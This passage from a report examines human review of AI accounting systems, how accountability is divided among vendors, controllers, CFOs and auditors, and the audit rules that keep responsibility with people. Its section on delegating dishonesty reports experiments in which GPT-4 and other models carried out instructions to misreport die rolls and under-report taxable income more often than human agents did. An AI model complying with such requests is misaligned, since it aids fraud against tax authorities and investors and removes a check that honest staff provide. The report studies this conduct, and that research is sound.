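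*Confirmation bias* also notes that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Their follow-up suggests that newer AI has not solved the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, combinations did 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

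For the follow-up, AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The results also varied widely between experiments. Human-AI combinations did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

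These averages count against assuming that a reviewer always helps, but they don't show that reviewing accounting entries is useless. Few companies know in advance whether the human or the AI is better at a given task, and on some tasks the reviewer has documents that the AI never saw. The best model far outscored licensed accountants on Mercor's simplified month-end tasks, so an accountant who overruled it without new information would probably make the results worse. This may not hold for the forecast behind a bank's loan-loss allowance, but nobody can score the human or the AI on that forecast on the reporting date.

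### Willingness and power to overrule

Choi and Xie found that experienced accountants do overrule AI, and more often when its confidence score is low. But according to *AI Output Quality Governance*, people's attitudes to AI were a better predictor of how many errors they caught than their expertise or financial incentives. People are also less likely to make corrections that take extra effort, so a company could let the reviewer reject an entry with one click and have someone else correct it. This would take more staff time but make it easier to disagree with the AI.

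An employee with only an "approve" button lacks power over the outcome, but so can a reviewer who has every formal right. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let the crew transfer steering between stations without realising it. A controller could make a similar mistake by switching off automatic posting in one program while an agent kept posting through another.

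### Green's criticism and a reply

Rules that require human review often assume all five premises. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight they require. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security, making faulty algorithms easier to adopt, and shifting blame from agencies and vendors to the human reviewer.

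Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan. An equivalent rule for a finance department would bar anyone from listing "controller review" as a safeguard until the company has measured how many errors the controller catches.

Crootof and colleagues agree that a carelessly placed reviewer is likely to be ineffective, but they point out that correcting errors is only one of nine roles a person can have. Others include giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it, slowing the process down and stopping it in an emergency. A supplier whose invoice the system has blocked needs somebody to appeal to, even if that person rarely changes the result. Review also leaves a record and may deter fraud if people expect someone to look.

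Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. Review seems to have helped a great deal, although the reviewed cases may have been different to begin with. Even with review, the error rate was far too high for accounting.

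The benefits that Crootof and colleagues list also don't require someone to glance at every entry. A company can offer appeals and keep records without that step. Random checks deter overbilling too. If the company thoroughly checks a random 20% of invoices, a supplier who pads ten of them has an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

### Ways to change the review

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. One method is to make them record their own estimate before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared forcing with ordinary explanations among 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Depending on the forcing version, people had to answer before seeing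 the suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it.

| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with explanations | 8% | 56% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong but barely changed their overall success rate. Judging from these averages, people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72% without it). Forcing would therefore suit decisions where accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a sound recommendation. Even with forcing, people given wrong suggestions did far worse than people who had no AI.

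The benefit of cognitive forcing may not carry over to professional judgment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that participants often found the most effective kinds of forcing frustrating or cumbersome.

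Explanations help mainly when they make an answer easy to check. In Commerford and Holman's experiment with accountants, longer memos narrowed the gap between human and AI advice, but the experiment couldn't show whether managers' figures became more accurate. Links to sources should help more because they make checking faster. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), clickable sources affect people's trust, which is a risk if the source doesn't support the claim.

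Warnings work best when they point to a specific problem. Fortune (2024) describes an experiment in which 140 research professionals at the consulting firm Accenture wrote two executive summaries from ChatGPT output, with likely errors and omissions highlighted. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the highlighting improved accuracy without significantly increasing the time taken. General expressions of doubt seem to help less. Raees and Papangelis report that showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, while *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can help, depending on the wording.

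A second automated check isn't affected by fatigue. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't count false alarms, which would matter to a company because someone has to investigate each one. Models can also make the same mistake, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did with the floor area of a new lease.

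| Design | What it changes | Main cost or risk | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate | The reviewer commits to an answer first | Duplicated work; her own error may stick | Online workers |
| Other cognitive forcing | The AI's answer is delayed or hidden | Delay and irritation | Online workers; psychiatric risk decisions |
| Source link for each claim | Checking takes less time | The link may lead to the wrong figure | People outside accounting |
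| Explanations | The reviewer sees reasons | Good prose may defend a wrong answer | Audit managers and others |
| Warnings | Attention goes to doubtful passages | Unmarked errors may look safe | Research professionals |
| Confidence-based routing | People see only doubtful entries | Nobody sees confident errors | Accountants at work, without random assignment |
| Random re-performance | The company learns the error rate | Most errors stay in the ledger | Sampling theory |
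| Seeded errors | The company learns how many errors reviewers catch | Planted errors could reach the ledger | Tests of AI reviewers |
| Second automated check | Another system reads the same work | False alarms and shared mistakes | Tests of AI reviewers |

### A protocol for accounting judgments

In November 2026 Huang and colleagues combined several of these designs in a protocol for accounting judgments that matter enough to justify the work. It has four stages:

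1. Before seeing any AI output, the accountant records her own conclusion, the main evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100%.
2. The system then shows its proposed conclusion, with a source for each claim and a list of missing information, unresolved assumptions and conditions that would change its answer.
3. The accountant rates her agreement from 1 to 7 and writes down what evidence she or the system left out, and where her reasoning differs.
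4. She signs a final conclusion, which may differ from the system's, and the record keeps all the earlier answers.

Huang and colleagues would let a model lead a calculation only if someone has already fixed the assumptions and can check the result independently. In their example, a loan balance of 1,000,000, a 3% default rate and a 40% loss on default give a calculated loss of 12,000. The record includes that figure but no conclusion about the allowance, because nobody has yet established that the economic forecast is adequate.

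The accountant has to open the listed sources. When Huang and colleagues searched Barclays' annual report for a £36 million allowance on certain British mortgages, the top result was the wrong page, which also showed £36 million. There, the figure was the total of another adjustment, and the amount for the loans in question was £7 million. The number, year and unit all matched, so a hurried reviewer could accept the page as support.

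Huang and colleagues don't claim that the protocol improves judgment and have not tested it on accountants. They warn that people may fill in the verification questions as a ritual, or become attached to a mistaken first estimate. Their software can check that a record is complete but not that it is correct. In a test, it accepted a record whose text and data fields referred to different figures.

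The proposed experiment would compare four groups of accountants. The first would work alone, the second would have AI advice, the third would have advice and verification, and the fourth would have both plus a chance to challenge the model. All four groups would record an independent estimate first, so the experiment couldn't show whether recording one helps.

COSO is more flexible. It asks for human checking in proportion to the risk, with options ranging from redoing all the AI's work to sampling exceptions. For forecasts and judgments, it calls for citations for every material output and a record of contrary information when reviewers disagree. It doesn't require accountants to make their own estimate first, but it does call for comparing forecasts with actual results. The four stages leave out this comparison, which is the only way to learn whether the signed conclusions were accurate.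 A bank could reasonably use both approaches for its loan-loss allowance, but the four stages would be too much paperwork for a $4,800 box invoice.

### Reviewing everything or redoing a sample

Suppose an AI accounting system proposes 1,000 entries in a month, 20 of them wrong, and the company can spend £4,000 on checking. At the earlier rate of £4 for five minutes, it can spend five minutes on each entry and catch 60% of the errors. Or it can pick 200 entries at random, spend 25 minutes redoing each from the original documents, and catch 95% of the errors among them.

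| | Quick review of all 1,000 | Careful re-performance of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the entries checked | 20 | 4 on average |
| Errors removed | 12 | 3.8 |
| Errors left in the ledger | 8 | 16.2 |
| Error rate the company observes (actual rate 2%) | 1.2% | 1.9% |

The full review corrects far more errors in this month's ledger than redoing a sample of entries from the documents. But it can mislead about how many errors the system makes. If reviewers find 12 errors, the total could be 12, 20 or 60, depending on whether they caught all of them, 60% or 20%. The sample gives an estimate that is nearly right on average, and redoing an entry is also more likely to reveal why it was wrong. If a single misread tax rule caused most of the errors, correcting how the system reads that rule would remove those errors from the other 800 entries too.

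One month's sample gives only a rough estimate. By chance, the company would often find only two errors or as many as five or six, so its estimate would typically miss the true rate by about 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 for the full review. The sample becomes more accurate than the full review over repeated months because chance variation averages out, while reviewers keep missing the same kinds of errors. After 12 such months, the typical miss would be about 0.3 points for the sample and still 0.8 for the full review.

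The company could correct the full review's estimate by planting known errors in a test copy of the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. If she caught 30 of 50, the company would estimate her catch rate at 60% and infer that the 12 real errors she found were part of a total of about 20. With only 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which would put the real total between 16 and 26.

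The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If the company planted only typing mistakes, it might measure a catch rate of 82%, as in the experiment on corporate reports, and conclude that the reviewer had found 12 of about 15 real errors. But if the real errors were conceptual and the reviewer caught only 31% of them, there would have been about 39, and about 27 would still be in the ledger.

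## Who is accountable for a delegated accounting decision

A company can delegate a decision to an AI accounting system, but if the decision is wrong, regulators and shareholders will want someone to explain it. The person who caused an error is not always the one who was responsible for preventing it, and neither is necessarily liable for the losses.

### One wrong allowance

Suppose the bank with $200 million of loans buys its default-rate model from a vendor. In November the vendor updates the model, and the new version treats borrowers with payment extensions as if they were paying normally. The model recommends a default rate of 2% when the bank's own records support 3%. The controller approves the rate without asking for a test of the update, the CFO signs the accounts and the auditor accepts the figure. The allowance is $1.6 million instead of $2.4 million. If the bank reports a pre-tax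 profit of $10 million, that profit is overstated by $0.8 million, which is probably material.

A person helps cause an error if acting differently would have kept it out of the published accounts. By that test, all four people and the model helped cause this error, so the test doesn't distinguish among them.

People are responsible for what it was their task to get right. The controller was responsible for reviewing the assumptions, and the auditor for gathering enough evidence for an opinion. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. The CFO has to explain the allowance to the board even if she had never heard of the update. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can impose damages or a penalty. It usually depends on a contract, a statute, or what the person knew or should have known.

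| | Part in the error | Task | Answers mainly to | Possible legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Changed the model | Supply software that meets the contract | The bank | Damages, often up to a cap in the contract |
| Controller | Approved the rate untested | Review the assumptions | The CFO | Mostly for knowing or reckless falsification |
| CFO | Signed the accounts | Fair accounts and working controls | The board, shareholders and regulators | False certification; loss of bonus |
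| Auditor | Accepted the figure | Enough evidence for an opinion | The audit committee, shareholders and regulators | Negligence claims; regulatory fines |

The vendor arguably contributed most to the error, but it will pay no more than $100,000 if the contract caps damages at a year's fees. The CFO can be liable without being at fault. US rules adopted in 2022 require a listed company that restates its accounts to recover bonuses its executives earned on the wrong figures, whoever made the mistake. A CFO whose bonus was 1% of pre-tax profit would have to return $8,000.

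The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in 1968 and added capacity, the ability to understand and control what one is doing. The controller and the model both contributed to the wrong figure, but the controller could have understood that the figure might mislead shareholders and decided to stop it for that reason. The main issue in Lehner and colleagues' account of accountability is whether software can do the same.

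### The argument from moral capacity

Lehner and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. An ethical decision requires the four components of Rest's model, described earlier: moral awareness, judgment, motivation and character.
2. AI systems lack these components.
3. They also work towards goals and under conditions that people set, so they lack true agency even if somebody formally gives them the power to decide.
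4. Humans and AI must therefore share accountability.

Rest's model describes how a person comes to act ethically, not what makes a decision fair to the people it affects. If the evidence supports a default rate of 3%, a bank that reports 3% treats its shareholders fairly, whether a conscientious banker or a spreadsheet produced the number. The first premise therefore helps to show that software isn't a moral agent. Lehner and colleagues also conclude that leaving decisions solely to AI "will result in unethical decisions", but the premise doesn't support this much stronger claim.

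The second premise rests on articles published between 2015 and 2020, before accountants had language models that could discuss ethics. In the coffee simulation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to join in circular trades, which looks like noticing a moral issue and acting on it. A refusal doesn't show whether a model has anything like moral motivation, but it makes the unqualified claim that AI lacks moral awareness harder to defend, at least as a description of how AI systems behave.

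The third premise seems weaker. A bookkeeper also works towards goals that other people chose, under rules she didn't write, and nobody concludes that she lacks agency. The relevant difference must be that she can question the goal, refuse an instruction or resign. Some AI systems can refuse too, though their developers largely decided what they would refuse.

The last step has the most serious problem, because it is hard to see how a system that lacks agency could bear a share of accountability. In their abstract, Lehner and colleagues argue that accountability is shared because AI lacks true agency, but in their conclusion they argue that it is shared because humans and AI have "shared agency". These reasons conflict unless "agency" means something different in each place. Perhaps in the conclusion it means only agreed power, which software can have. But that kind of power is not enough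 for accountability, since a thermostat has power over the heating and nobody holds it accountable for a cold office.

To bear a share of the accountability, a language model would have to explain the decision and suffer consequences for it. It can produce an explanation, but the text may not describe how it reached its figure. The model also has no money, licence or career to lose. The bank can retrain or withdraw it, but that is a repair made at the bank's expense, not a penalty on the model. Suppose investors lose $0.8 million because of the wrong allowance and a court assigns the model 30% of the accountability. The model can't pay its $240,000 share and nobody else does, so the investors bear that loss themselves.

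Courts regularly hold companies liable even though companies have no conscience, which counts against the claim that only moral agents can be liable. But unlike an AI system, a company has its own assets, and the people who control it stand to lose if it pays a fine. A law could make AI systems liable and require each one to carry insurance, but the vendor or the bank would still pay the premiums.

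### Sharing among people

A more plausible reading is that the people who build, buy and use the system share accountability for it. Several passages support this. Lehner and colleagues want developers and data providers to be accountable from the design stage, and they suggest that companies set up a committee to oversee their AI systems and review the decisions made with them. On this reading, the premises about moral capacity explain why the software is not itself accountable.

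Financial reporting already divides responsibility among several parties. Singh (2026), in *Audit can't replace a lender's due diligence*, reports a speech by Nitin Gupta, who chairs India's audit regulator. Gupta described five lines of defence, running from the people who prepare the accounts to the regulator, and said that none could be solely responsible. He also said that in cases of fraud, management and the auditor each have a duty to address it, and neither can substitute for the other.

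People can share accountability for a delegated decision in two ways. If four people divide one duty, each may assume that the others are checking, as Aghion and Tirole found with multiple principals. They can also each be fully accountable for a different task, in which case the auditor cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the CFO. An AI committee could strengthen or weaken accountability, depending on whether its minutes record who must test the next update.

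People and software can also divide the two parts of accountability. The system can supply some of the explanation, such as the model version, the inputs and the documents it used, while people bear all the consequences. This fits Lehner and colleagues' view that transparency has to come before accountability, and it is a reasonable reading of "shared between humans and AI". It is also a much weaker claim than it first appears, because paper records can supply part of an explanation in the same way.

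### Decisions with no moral content

Many accounting decisions don't seem to need moral judgment. Lehner and colleagues say that a moral issue arises when someone's behaviour can help or harm others, and it's hard to see who is harmed if a $4,800 bill for cardboard boxes is coded to office supplies instead of packaging. If no one is, an AI system's lack of moral awareness is no reason to keep it from coding the bill.

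The company still needs someone to answer for an entry that required no moral judgment. A tax inspector may ask about it, and the same mistake on thousands of invoices could be material. Accountability therefore can't depend only on whether a decision needed moral judgment, and the argument from Rest's model doesn't cover most entries in the ledger.

One point in the argument's favour is that moral content can be hard to see in advance. Recording a repair as equipment is usually a routine coding choice, but it becomes a moral one if the manager who benefits is $20,000 short of her profit target. Delaying supplier payments until January improves the year-end cash balance, but may leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff. A system that processes both as ordinary transactions may not flag them. The company can write rules, such as sending any reclassification in the last week of the year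 to a person, but only for cases it foresees.

### The rule that responsibility stays with a person

Audit regulators avoid the question of how much responsibility a machine bears by assigning it none. The bluntest statement of this position is in *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (2026), a staff paper published in July by India's National Financial Reporting Authority. It describes the auditor's responsibility as "non-delegable" and says that technology can inform an auditor's judgment but "cannot be invoked to explain away an inappropriate conclusion".

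The bank's auditor may use a model to help develop an independent estimate of the allowance, but she must test its output to the same standard as any other evidence. NFRA staff also expect her to evaluate the logic behind a risk score, record the tool's version and settings, and document her work so that an experienced outsider could follow it. They warn against letting faster work reduce the time for review and challenge. Relying too heavily on convincing output may breach the ethical duties of competence and due care, so an auditor could be at fault for how she used the tool.

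According to its disclaimer, the staff paper isn't a policy, standard or recommendation of the authority. But the staff present each principle as an existing obligation applied to technology, and the underlying Indian auditing standards bind auditors.

Britain has a similar arrangement. The FRC (2025) said that its first guidance on AI in audit introduced no new requirements. According to the FRC's *AI in Audit*, the regulator will assess firms only against the UK standards on auditing and quality management. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) nevertheless described the guidance as a set of regulatory expectations. A firm that ignores the guidance without a good reason may find it harder to show that it met the binding standards.

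In March 2026 the FRC said that the human auditor is always accountable, and that this accountability rests with audit firms and Responsible Individuals, the people whom firms authorise to sign audit reports. Under the accompanying guidance, the person reviewing a tool's output needs enough expertise to notice problems in it. The reviewer should consider whether the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know of the company, which may involve forming their own view for comparison.

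How much the signing partner reviews is a matter of judgment. The FRC accepts that less review may be enough if a tool has performed consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. It also accepts that firms usually can't obtain the data used to train a language model. They can still use the model, but may need to test it more. The partner can therefore be accountable for output from a model that nobody at her firm can fully inspect. She relies on the colleagues who tested it, much as she relies on a valuation specialist.

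The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has also started with guidance. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that the IAASB published the first of four guides to AI tools in November. The guides explain how to apply existing quality management standards and add no requirements. The IAASB plans to publish the guide on using and overseeing tools during an audit in April or May 2027. In August 2026 it proposed revisions to its standards on audit evidence. These will not be binding until the IAASB finalises them and countries adopt them.

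In the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026), participants described human oversight as non-negotiable but also expected agentic systems to eventually coordinate whole audits. These views are compatible only if the human overseer can intervene in the audit as well as observe it.

### Binding duties in the United States and the ethics code

American rules lead to the same result with little mention of AI. Under the PCAOB's supervision standard, AS 1201, the engagement partner is responsible for the engagement and for supervising the people who work on it. She needs to supervise more closely where the risk of misstatement is higher. The standard concerns people, so it has no special allowance for work that a junior auditor has passed to a chatbot.

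In 2024 the PCAOB amended its evidence standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to analyse electronic data. If the software flags unusual loans for investigation, the auditor has to determine whether they indicate a misstatement or a weak control, and can't just document that the software ran. The auditor also has to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outside and passed on. The amendments apply to firms that audit companies listed in the United States, for financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025.

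*The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, an Accounting Today opinion piece by someone who builds AI for auditors, reports that the PCAOB's acting chair warned in a December 2025 speech that overreliance on AI threatens professional scepticism. The speech creates no duty, but it may indicate what inspectors will look for. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, has since issued a practice aid. It advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its reporting, including in departments outside accounting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Under that advice, the bank's auditor would learn about the vendor's model before deciding how to test the allowance.

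Management's duty comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The chief executive and CFO certify that, to their knowledge, the company's financial report contains no materially untrue statement and fairly presents its finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditor and audit committee about significant weaknesses. An officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, with higher maximum penalties for wilful violations.

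The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) applies to accountants in companies as well as auditors, once a national body adopts it. Under revisions that took effect in December 2024, accountants who intend to use a technology's output must determine whether that use is appropriate for its purpose. Relevant factors include whether they can understand and explain the technology or have access to an expert who can, whether anyone has tested it, and whether the inputs are suitable. The code now treats undue reliance on technology, like undue reliance on a person, as a threat to objectivity. The controller who approved an untested update would have trouble meeting these requirements, even though she signed no certification.

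| Source | What a person relying on a system must or should do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley certification | Certify the accounts, to her knowledge, and take responsibility for controls | Yes, for chief executives and CFOs of companies that report to the US securities regulator |
| PCAOB standards | Supervise the work, evaluate the evidence and investigate what the software flags | Yes, for audits of US-listed companies |
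| IESBA code | Decide whether the output is fit for its purpose | Where a national body has adopted it |
| UK auditing and quality standards | Take responsibility for the audit, whatever tools it uses | Yes, for UK audits |
| FRC guidance on AI | Review output with enough expertise and in proportion to the risk | No |
| NFRA staff paper | Test tools and their output; never offer the tool as an excuse | No, but it restates binding standards |
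| IAASB guides on AI | Apply existing quality standards to AI tools | No |

The binding rules don't make anyone liable for every error. The CFO certifies the accounts to the best of her knowledge, and an auditor gives reasonable rather than absolute assurance. "Non-delegable" means that using a tool doesn't lower the standard of care. If the vendor had hidden the change and careful testing would have missed it, the controller, CFO and auditor might all have met their duties even though the allowance was wrong.

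### When the auditor's tool makes the client's decision

It can also be unclear whether a decision is the company's or the auditor's. Suppose the audit firm gives the bank access to the firm's default-rate model, and the bank adopts the model's estimate of 3%. The auditor then has to judge a figure that came from her own firm's software.

*FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) describes guidance that the FRC published on 16 November for such situations. The guidance covers auditors passing on insights and clients generating their own with the auditor's technology. The FRC identifies four threats to independence, two of which apply to the bank's case. The auditor may in effect help to manage the company (the management threat) or end up reviewing her own firm's work (the self-review threat). The other two are self-interest, for example if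 a firm appears to be showing off its technology to win future work, and familiarity, if it becomes too close to management.

An auditor who finds a weak control with AI can still tell the audit committee about it, because auditing standards require her to report it. According to Wraight, the risk arises when the work behind an insight isn't part of the audit. This guidance, like the FRC's other guidance on AI, adds no requirements, but it explains the Ethical Standard, which is binding.

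### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to holding a person accountable is that she may have had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

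One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out. They received much of the blame, even though the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve.

The bank's controller could easily be in the same position. Suppose her screen showed a green "validated" mark beside the 2%, but the mark came from a test of the model's previous version. Nobody had told her about the update, and the proposal arrived on the last evening of the close. Her name is on the approval, so an investigation would begin with her. The vendor would point to its contract, and the CFO would point to her approval. Under the non-delegation rule, she couldn't use the model as an excuse, although the real failure was that the bank had no process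 for testing updates.

Elish's argument rests on a few detailed cases, mostly from aviation and nuclear power, so it doesn't show how often this happens in accounting. But it does show a weakness in any rule that requires only that a named person approve an entry. Experiments with jurors and the outcomes of actual failures give some evidence of where blame falls.

Defenders of the rule can reply that settling in advance who is to blame gives companies a reason to control their tools. Lehner and colleagues similarly write that complexity doesn't relieve an organisation of accountability, since companies would otherwise have a motive to build complex systems to avoid it. They also cite work arguing that the provider of a very complicated algorithm should be responsible in place of management and auditors. That would encourage vendors to make their systems easier to understand, but it would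 also let a bank escape responsibility by buying a system that nobody understands. It seems better to keep the bank accountable to everyone else and have it hold the vendor accountable.

The reply works only if the blame reaches someone who can change the system. Suppose testing each update would cost the bank $60,000 and reduce the chance of an $800,000 loss from 10% to 2%. If the bank bears the whole loss, testing saves it $64,000 on average (0.08 × $800,000), which is more than the test costs. If the bank can shift half the loss onto other people, for instance by dismissing the controller and letting investors blame her, testing saves it only $32,000, and it won't test. A moral crumple zone therefore weakens the incentive that was supposed to justify the rule, as well as being unfair to the controller.

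This suggests holding each person accountable for the choices they control. The CFO, or whoever bought the model and set the deadline, should answer for the missing test. The controller should answer for what she could have checked with the time and information she had. That might include noticing that the default rate hadn't changed even though many borrowers had asked for extra time. Regulators' emphasis on firms as well as signing partners fits this approach, provided that inspectors also ask who configured the tool.

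Lehner and colleagues cite the view that people should be more accountable the more they know about a system's inner workings. On its own, this principle would let controllers reduce their accountability by skipping training. The IESBA code largely prevents this by making an adequate understanding of the technology, or access to an expert who has one, part of deciding whether to use it.

### Delegating dishonesty

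So far the allowance has been wrong by accident, but a CFO who wants a smaller one could also get it by delegating the decision and not looking closely at how the system reaches its figure. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate a task to a machine.

In their first study, 597 people in the United States saw the results of ten die rolls and were paid one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways: by writing a rule for each possible roll, by choosing one of three sets of examples to train it on, or by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results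 were very similar in a second study of 801 people, where delegation was voluntary and about half of those offered it accepted.

| How people reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | 75% |
| Chose the training examples | 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating morally easier. A person who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to admit to herself that she is cheating, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected, suggests that distance from the act makes cheating easier even when the instruction is plain.

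The 15% probably overstates the effect of the dial, because anyone who chose one of the five settings between the two ends counted as a partial cheat, even someone who moved it one notch thinking that a little attention to profit was harmless. However, different labels for the ends gave similar results. The drop to 50% is harder to dismiss, because one of the three sets of examples was entirely honest and people chose another.

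The researchers next asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than humans. The temptation to cheat seems to come mainly from being able to give vague instructions.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that, in the die task, human agents carried out requests to cheat fully 42% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 93% of the time. Both followed honest instructions in more than 96% of cases. The human agents were another 975 people, who could earn a bonus for following their instructions.

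The last study used a task closer to accounting. Participants earned income and could under-report it to evade tax, so cheating meant keeping money at other people's expense. Humans complied with fully dishonest requests 26% of the time and GPT-4 61% of the time. Three other models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also complied more often than humans.

The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, and all four models are now far behind the best, so the percentages don't predict what a CFO or a current system would do. But a company can lose a safeguard when it replaces staff with software. A CFO who wants a false allowance normally needs help from a controller or an analyst, and some of them will refuse. At the rates in the tax task, 74 of 100 dishonest requests would fail with human agents and only 39 with GPT-4. A rule that holds the CFO accountable doesn't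 replace those refusals, because it takes effect only after someone discovers the false figure.

Köbis and colleagues also tried instructions meant to stop the models from cheating. A strongly worded ban that named the specific task, placed alongside the user's request, worked best. General encouragement to behave ethically did less. A bank could similarly instruct its AI system never to change a default rate to reach a profit target. A CFO who could edit the instructions could delete this ban, so the company should give someone else control of them.

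Delegation to software has one advantage for accountability, because a system can log every prompt and setting, while a spoken hint to an analyst that "we need a better number" may leave no record. If the CFO changed a setting to give more weight to profit and less to accuracy two days before year-end, an investigator could find the change, as long as the CFO could not edit the log.

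## What has followed when accepted outputs were wrong

When a company's accounts turn out to be badly wrong, investors in the United States can sue its auditor. A jury may then decide whether the auditor was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable auditor would have been. To learn how an auditor's use of AI affects that decision, researchers ask people to act as jurors and give them one of several versions of a short, invented lawsuit. The audit fails in every version, but in some versions AI did part of the work.

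### Experiments with jurors

Two of these experiments found that AI increases blame. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied audit data analytics, which often flag more exceptions than an audit team can investigate. Jurors judged the auditor more negligent when AI chose which exceptions to follow up than when team members did. In *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* (2022), jurors were more likely to return a negligence verdict when AI had performed an audit procedure than when human auditors had. The difference was larger for complex tasks, and jurors' lower trust in the AI-based approach statistically explained part of it. The abstract gives no sample size or verdict rates, so an audit firm couldn't use it to estimate its extra risk. But the pattern suggests that using AI to estimate a bank's loan losses is riskier than using it to match invoices.

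AI can also reduce blame. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, Libby and Witz (2024) ran two experiments that varied whether a person or AI performed the procedures and how careful the audit firm had been about its independence. An apparent conflict of interest, such as a partner hoping to sell consulting work to the client, gives jurors a reason to suspect that the auditor was lenient with management. The conflict had less effect on liability when the auditor used AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, a summary for practitioners, they add that firms can use AI to reinforce the impression of objectivity.

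These findings are compatible if jurors doubt AI's competence but not its impartiality. Using AI would then help a firm that jurors suspect of favouritism and hurt one they suspect of carelessness. Jurors may overestimate AI's impartiality, though, because the partner who wants the consulting work could also decide which loans the software examines.

Using more technology sometimes reduces blame. *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Carlson, 2023) summarises an experiment in which auditors either tested a sample or used advanced analytics. If the auditors had given the client's internal controls a clean opinion, jurors thought those who tested a sample were more negligent than those who used analytics. Jurors blamed auditors less if they had publicly reported that the controls were weak.

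More thorough work can also raise jurors' expectations. *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence* reports four experiments on this. A larger test sample directly reduced the chance of a negligence verdict, but it also led jurors to think that a prudent auditor would test more, which pushed the chance back up. Similarly, if an auditor uses software that reads all 100,000 of a client's invoices and still misses a false one, a jury may find it harder to excuse her than an auditor who sampled 200, even though she did far more.

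In those experiments, the auditor used the technology. *Shifting Human/Technology Agency and Auditor Legal Liability* (2020) instead considers a client whose system processes transactions with little human involvement. It predicts that jurors will shift blame from the auditor to the system, even though people build and audit the system and the auditor's liability should not change. That would be the reverse of a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine's failure.

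Most lawsuits against audit firms settle before trial, so jurors influence the outcome mainly through what lawyers expect them to decide. In England, judges decide nearly all civil negligence claims without a jury. Several of the experiments were run before most people had used a language model, and jurors' views of AI may have changed since.

### Following or overruling a recommendation

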